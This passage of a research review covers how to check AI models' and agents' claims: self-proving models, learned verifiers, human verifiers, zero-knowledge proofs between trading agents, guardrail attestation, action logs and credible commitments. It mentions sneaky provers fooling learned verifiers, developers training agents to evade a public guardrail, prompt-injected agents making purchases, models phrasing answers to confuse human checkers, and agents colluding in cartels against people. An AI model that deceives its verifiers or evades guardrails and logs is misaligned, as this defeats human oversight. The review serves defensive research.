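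On 1,024 primary-school problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time alone and 56.9% with a translator, which kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases. A single prover, trained with a method similar to Kirchner and colleagues', was right only 22.3% of the time. This comparison may exaggerate the benefit of a separate translator, because the single prover couldn't reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may be another main cause of its lower accuracy.

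The method clearly preserves accuracy. The translated solutions also became shorter and better organised, but Kim and Lee didn't test them on people, so it is less clear that they are easier for people to check. The method also doesn't show the verifier how the solver really reached its answer. This isn't a problem for checking the answer, because a correct proof is convincing however the result was found.

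### Self-proving models

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train only the prover. A person writes the verifier for a particular task and proves that it is sound. The model then learns to give an answer and convince this verifier that the answer is correct.

Suppose the task is to find the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, which is 6. The proof consists of two whole numbers, $-1$ and 3. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that

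$$84 \times (-1) + 30 \times 3 = 6.$$

Any common divisor of 84 and 30 also divides the left side of this equation, so it divides 6 and can't be larger than 6. If the model instead output 12, the verifier would reject it because 12 doesn't divide 30. If it output 3, no valid proof would exist, because every sum of multiples of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6. Multipliers like these, called Bézout coefficients, exist for every pair of whole numbers that aren't both zero, so the verifier is complete. It also never accepts a wrong answer.

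Amit and colleagues define the *verifiability* of a model $P_\theta$ as the probability that the verifier $V$ accepts:

$$\mathrm{ver}(\theta) = \Pr_{x \sim \mu,\; y \sim P_\theta(x)}\left[V \text{ accepts } y \text{ after questioning } P_\theta\right],$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of questions and $y$ is the model's answer to the question $x$. If the verifier's soundness error is $s$, a model with verifiability $\beta$ is right at least a fraction $\beta - s$ of the time.

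*Transcript learning* trains the model on conversations that the verifier has accepted. The developer can collect them by running an honest prover, if an efficient one exists. Otherwise, the developer may be able to work backwards. For example, a model might learn to certify that a number $p$ is prime by listing the prime factors of $p - 1$, which are generally hard to find. The developer can choose the factors first, multiply them, add 1, and keep the result if it is prime. However, the model may learn the patterns of this construction and fail on numbers from other sources.

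*Reinforcement learning from verifier feedback* requires no transcripts from the developer. The model answers questions and tries to prove its answers, and training reinforces the attempts that the verifier accepts. The model must already succeed sometimes, because rejected attempts contribute nothing to training. Amit and colleagues therefore suggest starting with transcript learning.

They tested both methods on a small language model with 6.3 million parameters and pairs of numbers up to 10,000.

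| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcripts, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcripts with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Learning from verifier feedback took four million training steps, compared with 100,000 for transcript learning. The biggest improvement came from including intermediate steps from Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for finding greatest common divisors. The model also proved its answers for many pairs of numbers that needed more steps than its training examples showed, so it had learned to do more than copy the steps.

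A model can be much worse at proving its answers than at getting them right. With plain transcript learning, the verifier rejected 39.7% of the answers, but about 97% of the rejected answers were correct, so a rejection was almost no evidence that an answer was wrong. With intermediate steps, the verifier rejected only 4% of the answers, and about two thirds of those rejected were correct.

A computer can find the greatest common divisor of two such numbers almost instantly, so nobody needs a model for this task. The experiment shows only that a model can learn to prove its answers. Harder tasks may need much longer proofs, such as a proof that no shorter delivery route exists. Amit and colleagues prove a bound on the number of transcripts needed for training, and the bound grows with the square of the number of tokens in the prover's messages. A proof a hundred times as long would raise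 the bound by a factor of 10,000. The theorem also assumes that the training problem has a simple mathematical shape, which is generally not true for large neural networks.

According to Amit and colleagues, developers have since widely adopted verifier feedback under the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. In many such set-ups, however, a program checks the model's answer against a stored solution. This works during training, but a user with a new question has no stored solution. A self-proving model's verifier needs only the question, the answer and the proof.

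### Worst-case and average soundness

A self-proving model may work badly on unfamiliar questions, because its verifiability is an average over questions drawn from $\mu$. The verifier's soundness doesn't depend on $\mu$, so if the model gets worse, or someone replaces it with a stronger, dishonest one, the user may see more rejections but can still trust the accepted answers.

A learned verifier has no such guarantee. Kirchner and colleagues require it only to resist provers from the same model family, and in practice they measured how well it resisted particular attacks. They call these attacks "far from complete" and say there is no simple way to test a verifier against every sneaky prover. A verifier that withstands today's models could fail against a more capable one.

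More random testing doesn't solve this problem, because a dishonest prover can search for the rare answers that the verifier wrongly accepts. Running the verifier several times doesn't help much either. Repetition works for a sound verifier because it makes new random choices each time, but a learned verifier's mistakes may come from its weights. If a particular phrase makes it accept a wrong solution, it will probably accept that solution every time.

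Hammond and Adam-Day describe two ways to bring a learned verifier closer to a worst-case guarantee. If the problem is regular enough, a verifier that does well on a large sample also does nearly as well as possible on its hardest inputs. Alternatively, another player can learn to choose the inputs on which the verifier does worst. The guarantee then depends on whether that player can find every kind of bad input. Their experiments didn't use the more advanced methods that their theory suggests.

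Learned verifiers can be sound in the worst case if the learner has a short list of candidates and knows that one of them is perfect. It can discard every candidate that rejects a known correct proof, and then accept a new proof only if all the remaining candidates accept it. The perfect verifier is among them, so no wrong proof gets through. The learner may reject some correct proofs, but *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) proves that the rate of these rejections falls roughly in proportion to the number of candidates divided by the number of known correct proofs. For a thousand candidates and a rate of 1%, that means on the order of 100,000 correct proofs. A neural network has far too many possible settings of its weights for this method, and there may be no perfect verifier among them.

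Worst-case soundness also requires somebody to define the right answer exactly and design a verifier for it. Amit and colleagues' methods further require training a separate model for each task. A learned verifier can be applied to many more tasks, and it can still be useful if the user knows how reliable it is on the given task.

In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) used language models as prover and verifier without special training. The prover answers a question and supports its answer with three to five claims. The verifier challenges the weakest claim, then accepts the answer, rejects it or makes another challenge. The system reports high confidence in an answer only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

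On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was the verifier. The system was confident about 77% of the questions and right on 84.2% of those, about 30 points more than on the rest. With GPT-5.4 and a smaller version of it, the system was confident about only 43% of the questions but right on 97.6% of those. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions, this gap in accuracy disappeared with some weak pairs of models. Sometimes the answers that the verifier accepted were less accurate than the others, so a user relying on the GPQA results would have trusted the less accurate answers.

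### People as verifiers

People who question a model make mistakes too. They misread figures, get tired, and may believe a fluent but wrong explanation. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* works out when their questions can still give a guarantee. The person asks for a detail and checks it, rejects the claim at the first failed check, and accepts once enough checks have passed. The guarantee requires three numbers, which the person must know in advance:

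- $q$, the highest probability that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, whatever the model says;
- $c$, the lowest probability that the person carries out a check correctly;
- $a$, the lowest probability that an honest model gives an adequate answer.

If a wrongly executed check might always pass, a false claim passes a single check with probability at most $\bar q = 1 - c(1 - q)$. After $n$ checks, the person accepts a false claim with probability at most $\bar q^{\,n}$ and a true one with probability at least $(ac)^n$. The checks need not be independent, but the limits for a single check must hold at every stage of the conversation.

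More checks therefore catch more false claims but also give a true claim more chances to fail. In one of the paper's examples, any number of checks from two to eleven keeps false acceptances below 10% and false rejections below 20%. If the checks are weaker or the person is less reliable, it may be impossible to meet both targets with any number of checks.

Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule meets 20 requirements, such as that no speaker has to be in two places at once. The organiser checks one requirement at random each time, so a schedule with one conflict passes a correct check with probability 19/20. If the organiser carries out 95% of the checks correctly, a schedule must pass 62 checks to bring the risk of accepting a bad one below 5%. But a good schedule is then guaranteed to be accepted only about 4% of the time, even if the model always answers adequately. The organiser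 would do better to check each requirement once, which also limits the risk to 5% and accepts a good schedule at least 36% of the time.

Random checks work better if each one is likely to expose an error, as in Freivalds' test of a matrix product. In the paper's example, five such tests limit false acceptances to 3.3% and accept a correct product at least 91% of the time. Multiplying the matrices by hand is exact in theory, but a person makes a mistake up to 6.2% of the time, above the 5% target. This comparison depends on an assumption about how demanding the multiplication is. If it were half as demanding, doing it by hand would also meet the target.

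People usually want to follow up on suspicious answers instead of asking only random questions. They can do this without losing the guarantee if they decide in advance how often to check at random. If they check at random half the time, the guaranteed chance of catching an error in each round halves, because a clever model might steer the other questions towards harmless details.

$c$ is the hardest number to establish. It has to hold even when a model phrases its answers to confuse the person, so an average from ordinary use isn't enough. The paper's simulations used a language model in place of the person, so they don't show how reliably a person would carry out the checks. Answers that the verifier model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. In two further tests, the verifier rejected most of the wrong answers that the prover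 had been told to defend.

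## How can agents check one another's claims and actions?

An organiser who questions a model about a conference schedule can see the schedule, but when two companies' agents do business, much of what one side needs to know is in the other's private records. CCTI's *Trust infrastructure for AI agents* describes a manufacturer's agent looking for a new supplier for a component. A supplier's agent replies that its firm meets the specification, has a low carbon footprint and is financially stable. The firms have never dealt with each other, so the supplier won't show the manufacturer its private records.

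The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), a British research centre announced in October 2026, proposes that companies keep such records secret and prove claims about them in zero knowledge.

### A purchase from an unknown supplier

Suppose the component is a steel bracket and the manufacturer sets three conditions. The bracket must carry a certain load, the electricity used to make it must cause at most 2 kg of carbon dioxide emissions, and the supplier must have cash worth at least 1.2 times its debts due within a year. The purchase could go as follows.

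1. The supplier gathers records that outsiders have signed: a laboratory's load test, a bank statement, an accountant's list of debts and the readings of an electricity meter. The meter recorded 120,000 kWh last quarter, and the power company has signed a figure of 0.2 kg of carbon dioxide per kWh.
2. The supplier's agent puts all its records into a hash tree and sends the root as a commitment.
3. It produces a zkSNARK showing that the records match the root, that the signatures are valid and that the figures meet the conditions. The supplier made 15,000 brackets, so for emissions the agent has to prove that $120{,}000 \times 0.2 = 24{,}000$ kg is at most $2 \times 15{,}000 = 30{,}000$ kg.
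4. The manufacturer's agent checks the certificate against the root, the conditions and the public keys of the signers it accepts. It learns that the conditions hold but sees none of the figures.
5. The agents sign a contract that quotes the root. If a dispute arises, a court can order the supplier to open the records, and the supplier can't replace them with others.

The manufacturer still has to trust somebody at every step.

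| Step | Whom or what the manufacturer trusts |
|---|---|
| Signed records | the laboratory, the bank, the accountant, the power company, and whoever made and installed the meter |
| Commitment | the hash function, and the supplier to include every relevant record |
| Proof | the cryptography, and the people who turned the conditions into a circuit |
| Verification | its own software and its list of accepted keys |
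| Agreement | the courts, and the supplier to deliver brackets like the one the laboratory tested |

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) notes that a valid certificate doesn't prove that the conditions were well chosen or that the circuit encodes them correctly.

Proving that a secret number is below a limit takes little computing. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) describes a working system in which agents do this. The prover commits to the number $v$ by sending $C = vG + rH$, where $G$ and $H$ are public points on an elliptic curve and $r$ is a random number that hides $v$. For a limit $L$, anyone can compute $LG - C$, which is a commitment to $L - v$. The prover then shows that $v$ and $L - v$ both lie in a fixed range, such as 0 to $2^{32} - 1$.

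The range matters because field arithmetic has no negative numbers. With a limit of 30 tonnes, a field of 101 elements and a range from 0 to 63, emissions of 24 tonnes leave a difference of 6, which is in the range. Emissions of 33 tonnes leave $-3$, which is 98 in this field and so outside the range.

In Gopalakrishna's test case, a trading agent proved that a client's order of \$7.35 million was below a cap of \$10 million. The proof also covered the order's reference and a fresh random value from the verifier, so the agent couldn't reuse it for another order. On one processor core, a 32-bit range proof took 6.2 milliseconds to produce and 1.0 to check, and was 608 bytes long. A limit requires two range conditions, so the real times may be up to twice as long. The system uses Bulletproofs, which rely on elliptic curves, so the attacks reported in 2026 may affect it.

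### Valid proofs of false claims

*Announcing the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI)* (Kleppmann, 2026) raises the objection that cryptography can only relate one number to another. Suppose the supplier really made 10,000 brackets, so each caused 2.4 kg of emissions, which is over the limit. If the supplier enters 15,000 instead, its agent can still produce a valid certificate, because the meter readings are genuine and no outsider signed the production figure.

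Gopalakrishna considers this gap between records and reality a more serious limit than proving time. The usual remedy is to have someone sign each figure at its source, as a laboratory can sign its test results for a secret molecule. *Emission Impossible* (Man, Jaffer and colleagues, 2025) applies this to electricity. A chip in the meter signs each reading, and the meter's manufacturer signs the chip's public key. A certificate authority, which vouches for the owners of keys, signs the manufacturer's public key. A data centre can then prove that this chain of signatures is valid without revealing the readings.

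Bank records need another method because a customer could forge the record of a session. TLS, the encryption that protects websites, uses a key that the bank and its customer share. A tool called TLSNotary splits the customer's part of the work between the customer and another party, such as the manufacturer's agent, so that neither can alter the downloaded data alone. If a separate notary does the job and signs the result for later readers, the notary and the supplier could forge a statement together.

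| Source | What the check establishes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Smart meter | this device signed this reading | someone has bypassed the meter or connected it wrongly |
| Bank's website | the bank's server sent these transactions | the payments were for sham purchases |
| Certification body | this body issued the certificate | the inspector was careless, or conditions have since changed |
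| Signed email | this domain's mail server sent the text | the text is false |
| Attested software | a known program produced the commitment | someone gave the program false data |

For attested software, Gopalakrishna ties the hardware's signature and the proof together so that nobody can replace one and keep the other. The tests used a mock signing authority, so they show that the protocol runs, but not that it is secure on real hardware.

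Consistent records from several sources are harder to fake than a record from one. The supplier could be required to prove that its production figure fits its sales invoices and that the invoices fit the payments in its bank account. To claim 5,000 brackets it never made, it would then need a customer willing to pay for them or pretend to. Two firms working together could still pass this check by sending each other money and genuine-looking invoices.

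### Finding records that someone left out

A signature protects the records the supplier presents, but a solvency test also requires that the supplier have no other debts. One loan from a second bank can make the claim of solvency false, just as one page can disprove the claim that a company broke no law.

Kleppmann's example of low-carbon steel has the same difficulty. A steelmaker could prove from its bank transactions and invoices that it bought plenty of renewable electricity and green hydrogen but no coke. It would also have to prove that it isn't reselling another producer's steel. If it paid for coke from an account it didn't disclose, every proof about the disclosed account would still be valid.

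Totals can expose some omissions. Man and colleagues calculate a cloud customer's emissions as

$$\text{carbon intensity} \times \text{total energy} \times \text{customer's share}.$$

Suppose a data centre has ten equal customers. If the operator tells each one that its share of the emissions is 5%, the shares add up to only 50%, so the operator cannot prove that they total 100%. The operator could invent an eleventh customer and assign it the other half. To prevent this, Man (2025) also compares each customer's share with its invoice. The invented customer would need invoices as large as those of all the real customers together, and these would have to appear in the operator's accounts.

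In a later version of *Emission Impossible*, Man and Kleppmann (2026) estimate that an operator with a million customers would pay \$150 a month plus one cent for each customer who asks for a report. If every customer asked once in a month, the bill would be about \$10,150. Each proof is 37 kilobytes, and a customer can check it in less than a second. The estimate covers only emissions from electricity and excludes the cost of the meters.

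Man and colleagues expect manual audits to remain necessary, because someone has to look for a meter the operator left out or an emissions figure for the wrong region. Proofs allow frequent automatic checks between audits.

### Proving that an agent applied a filter

An agent may have to prove claims about its own conduct as well as about its firm. Many developers say they supervise their agents with a *guardrail*, a program that blocks forbidden inputs, outputs or actions, but users can't see whether it is running.

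In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) run a public guardrail and a private agent in a protected area of an Amazon server. The hardware signs a hash of the guardrail program together with a hash of the user's request and the agent's response. A user can check this signature without learning how the agent works. In simulated attacks, the check detected every change to the guardrail, the response or the signed statement.

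Answers took 25% to 38% longer, signing took about a tenth of a second, and checking took five milliseconds. The server cost 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary one, but still only 19 cents an hour. A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the hardware, but if the guardrail is itself a language model, proving its inference would take a lot of computation.

The guardrail also has to work. In the same experiments, the content filter caught only 54% of the unsafe material, so an agent could still have a valid proof for the 46% it missed. A dishonest developer can also study the public filter and teach the agent to evade it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising their system as proof of safety.

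The signed statement also does not show where the machine is, which matters because physical attacks can defeat such hardware. In *Mind the Gap*, Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) propose adding a proof that the machine is in the data centre of an identifiable provider.

Checking a spending cap, for example, only requires comparing two numbers, so it needs no language model. Deciding whether a message is suitable for a client takes judgement, and Gopalakrishna notes that a system can record a model's judgement and the information it was based on but can't prove that the judgement was right.

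### Action logs

An agent's log is more useful if nobody can change it afterwards. In a *hash chain*, each entry contains the hash of the one before. If someone changes entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. An operator that controls the signing key could still rewrite everything from entry 500 onwards, so another party needs to keep a copy of a later hash.

This protects the *integrity* of existing entries. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes integrity from *completeness*, which means that every action has an entry. To check completeness, an auditor needs a record that the agent doesn't write.

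In Zhao's constructed example, a firm says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For emails with attachments, an auditor compares three records: the agent's own log, the approvals on an authorisation server, and the deliveries listed by a mail gateway through which every external email must pass. One email has a confirmation in the agent's chat window but no approval on the server. If the server's record is complete, this exception disproves the claim. For another email, the server's record has been lost, so the auditor can't tell whether a person approved it. To support the claim, the auditor would need the gateway's complete list and a valid approval for each email on it.

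*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) describes a system meant to make unrecorded actions impossible. It separates the model that plans an action from the gateway that allows or refuses it, the program that carries it out and the program that records it. Only the program that carries out actions has the necessary passwords and keys, so a hijacked model can propose a payment but can't make one without it being recorded.

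In a preliminary prototype on one machine, this added 2.7 milliseconds to a simple task and 4.4% to the running time of a larger batch. A typical record of eight events took up about a kilobyte. Rhodes and Kang's security theorem has a separate term for the chance that an action goes unrecorded. Cryptography can't reduce this chance, which depends on whether the operator has blocked every way to act without being recorded. A single leaked password may be enough to allow unrecorded actions.

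*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol in which the service that receives an agent's request keeps a record of it. The service signs a receipt, encrypts it for the agent's owner and publishes it in a public log that nobody can alter without detection. If the agent reports 40 purchases and the owner finds 41 receipts, one purchase is missing from the report. The method fails if the service colludes with the agent's operator, and an action that involves no outside service produces no receipt. Figuera also admits that services currently have no reason to issue receipts.

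*Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a program that must sign every agent request that requires a credential, and that records each one. It also signs a "heartbeat" at regular intervals. An administrator can switch the program off, but doing so leaves a visible gap in the heartbeats. The gap doesn't show what the agent did in the meantime.

Two companies can also compare their records of a transaction. *Startup Action State launches tools for verifying interactions between AI agents* (Gillin, 2026) describes open-source software that lets a buyer record what it ordered and paid, and a seller record what it accepted and says it delivered. Differences between the two records show where to investigate. Action State's founder says that a preserved record may be inaccurate and that the software can't verify that either party fulfilled the agreement.

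Zhao notes that the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, with the first of these duties applying from December 2027. The Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

### Whom does an agent act for?

The supplier also needs to know that the manufacturer will honour what its agent signs. The manufacturer can give the agent a *mandate*, a signed statement of what the agent may do, such as buying up to 10,000 brackets for at most £50,000 before February. The supplier checks the signature and compares the order with the limits.

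*Provable Authority* (2026) describes several industry systems of this kind. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses a hash to tie signed mandates to the contents of a transaction. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets merchants check an agent's identity.

Agents with a valid mandate can still overspend. Suppose two of the manufacturer's agents share the £50,000 limit and each places a £40,000 order at the same moment. If both check the limit before either order counts against it, both orders go through. To prevent this, the protocol in *Provable Authority* reserves the money before issuing a single-use credential.

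Verifying an agent's identity does not establish what it is permitted to do. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) proposes proofs that cover the agent, the particular request, its context and the policy together, so that an agent can't use a credential for one action to authorize another. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and offers a prototype as evidence that it is feasible.

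An agent's identity and permissions do not show that it is reliable. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) compares agent credentials to banks' identity checks on customers, and treats reliability as a separate claim that needs its own evidence. Some designs put a hash of the model's weights into the agent's credential, so changing the model invalidates the credential. But *AI Identity* (2026) finds that none of these methods can verify whether an agent's reasoning is genuine or has been manipulated. For example, a malicious web page might trick an agent into buying useless brackets from the attacker, within its spending limit and with a valid mandate.

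### Who reveals first?

If the supplier has to prove everything before the manufacturer proves anything, a competitor could pose as a buyer to learn about the supplier. The manufacturer's agent could instead start by proving that it has a mandate and enough money for the order. The supplier's agent would then prove that the supplier meets the specification, and could leave the more sensitive claims about the supplier's finances until the two agents had almost agreed on a price.

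Zero knowledge limits what each proof reveals, but a buyer can learn more by combining the answers to many questions. A buyer that may ask whether the supplier's cash exceeds any chosen amount can halve the remaining range with each question, so twenty answers are enough to find a figure among a million possibilities. The supplier should therefore decide in advance which conditions it will prove and to whom. Gopalakrishna has a governance team sign the permitted conditions. This also stops a hijacked agent from proving that it meets a much looser limit than the real one.

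Exchanging valuable data for money is harder. If the manufacturer buys a design file, whoever sends the file or the money first risks getting nothing in return. In 1999, Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner proved that no protocol can guarantee a fair exchange without a trusted third party. The third party can be a program that holds the money.

1. The supplier encrypts the file and sends it with a hash of the key. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that the key with this hash unlocks a file that meets the agreed conditions.
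2. The manufacturer pays into an escrow program, which will release the money to the supplier in return for a key with the right hash.
3. The supplier hands in the key and gets paid, and the manufacturer uses the key to unlock the file. If the supplier misses the deadline, the manufacturer gets its money back.

*Optimistic Verifiable Claims* (2026), which studies bidding for manufacturing work, points out that ordinary escrow can check a key, a payment or a hash, but not whether a hidden design is printable. Without a proof that the design is printable, a manufacturer might pay for a key to a worthless file.

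The physical brackets can't be encrypted. An escrow program can hold the payment until a carrier or laboratory signs a statement about the delivery, but both firms then have to trust it.

### Can an agent make a credible promise?

A proof about past records doesn't show what an agent will do next. Suppose the supplier must spend £200,000 on tools before it can make the brackets. Once the supplier has bought them, the manufacturer could demand a lower price, because the tools are useless for anything else. A supplier that expects this may turn down the deal.

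*Scaling Trust* (2026), a programme thesis from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, suggests that agents could make *credible commitments*, binding themselves to a future action in a way that others can verify. They might also inspect one another's code, which human negotiators can't do.

Game theorists have studied programs that read each other's code. Suppose two firms can each share useful cost data. If both share, each gains £30,000. If only one shares, it loses £10,000 and the other gains £50,000. If neither shares, neither gains anything. Each firm does better by keeping its data secret, whatever the other does, so ordinary firms that meet only once would both gain nothing.

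Suppose each firm now hands the decision to a program that shares the firm's data if the two firms' programs are identical and otherwise keeps it secret. If both firms use this program, both share. A firm that changes its program gets nothing instead of £30,000, so neither has a reason to change. Moshe Tennenholtz developed this idea in 2004 and called it *program equilibrium*. With hardware attestation, the firms could compare hashes of the programs without showing each other the code.

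The promise holds only if the program controls the outcome. If the manufacturer's managers can cancel the order by telephone, a proof about the agent's code gives the supplier little assurance. The manufacturer could instead put the price into escrow, under a fixed rule that releases it to the supplier when the brackets pass their test. This makes the promise credible, but it ties up the money and requires both firms to foresee possible disputes.

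A short rule is easy to read, but a proof that an agent runs a large neural network with certain weights doesn't show how the agent will respond to a new offer. For now, an agent's promises are most credible when a simple program enforces them and the language model can't override it.

Credible commitments also have harmful uses. An agent could commit to a threat as easily as to a promise. ARIA warns that agents with these tools might form cartels against people.

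### Research programmes and age checks

According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the Scaling Trust programme has nearly £50 million. It pays for open-source tools, theoretical research and an "Arena" where agents will compete. The first projects include models that learn to prove their answers and watermarks in robots' movements.

In the Arena, agents will negotiate and carry out tasks while others try to make them break their security rules. ARIA will score the agents on how much they achieve and how well they follow the rules. ARIA had planned to launch the Arena in the third quarter of 2026, but its *Scaling Trust* web page now lists early 2027.

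CCTI received £2.4 million from this programme. The University of Cambridge runs the centre with the SINE Foundation, the research group Ink & Switch and the start-up Light Squares. Its hypothesis is that cryptographic proofs will let agents reach agreements that people, or AI systems without cryptography, would not. Kleppmann says the centre will test this with prototypes based on language models and measure how much the proofs help. The result will depend heavily on what the prototypes are compared with. Agents that can only accept or reject an unverified claim are easy to outperform, but real companies can also ask for samples, references and guarantees.

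Age checks are the application of zero-knowledge credentials closest to everyday use. A government signs a digital identity document that contains a birth date. The holder's phone then proves that the signature is valid and that the birth date is at least 18 years ago, without revealing anything else to the website. Google announced in 2025 that it was building such proofs into its Wallet app. Stapelberg (2025) reports in *Opening up ‘Zero-Knowledge Proof’ technology to promote privacy in age assurance* that Google then released its software as open source and was working with the German savings bank group Sparkasse on age checks in the EU. Gopalakrishna notes that the EU's law on digital identity wallets names zero-knowledge proofs as a technology for member states to integrate.

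An age check is much easier than the supplier's task. Governments already record birth dates, a birth date never changes, and one simple condition serves millions of people. The supplier has to combine figures from several sources, some of which don't yet sign anything, and each customer may want different conditions.

### Would contracts and auditors be cheaper?

A sceptic could point out that the manufacturer in the example already relies on a laboratory, an accountant and a bank. The accountant could sign a statement that the supplier passed the solvency test, and the manufacturer's agent could check the signature without a zero-knowledge proof. If such an audit costs £6,000 a year and 200 customers rely on it, that is £30 per customer.

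Contracts can cover much of the rest. The manufacturer could order 100 brackets, test them and pay a month after delivery. If the supplier lied about the load, the manufacturer would find out before paying. Insurance can cover the supplier's bankruptcy. Firms that deal with each other regularly also have reputations to protect, although reputation is a weak safeguard if a dishonest agent can return the next day under a new name.

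Cryptography also adds work. *Optimistic Verifiable Claims* reports that proving is still slow and complicated enough to be a burden in routine industrial bidding. *Confidentiality-Preserving Verifiable Business Processes through Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) says that most companies are unfamiliar with the technology. The one-cent emissions reports suggest that the proofs needn't be expensive. The larger costs are probably in installing signed meters, connecting accounting systems and agreeing on how to calculate the figures.

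The sceptic's case is strong for the load test and fairly strong for solvency, but weaker for emissions, because no test of a finished bracket reveals how much carbon dioxide the power station emitted. Buyers can't discover a false emissions figure after delivery, so deferred payment and reputation offer them little protection. Man and colleagues also argue that the figures change too often for an auditor to verify every claim along a supply chain. Even for emissions, the number of customers matters. A cloud operator can spread the cost of meters and software over a million customers, while a small bracket maker with three might do better to pay for an annual audit.
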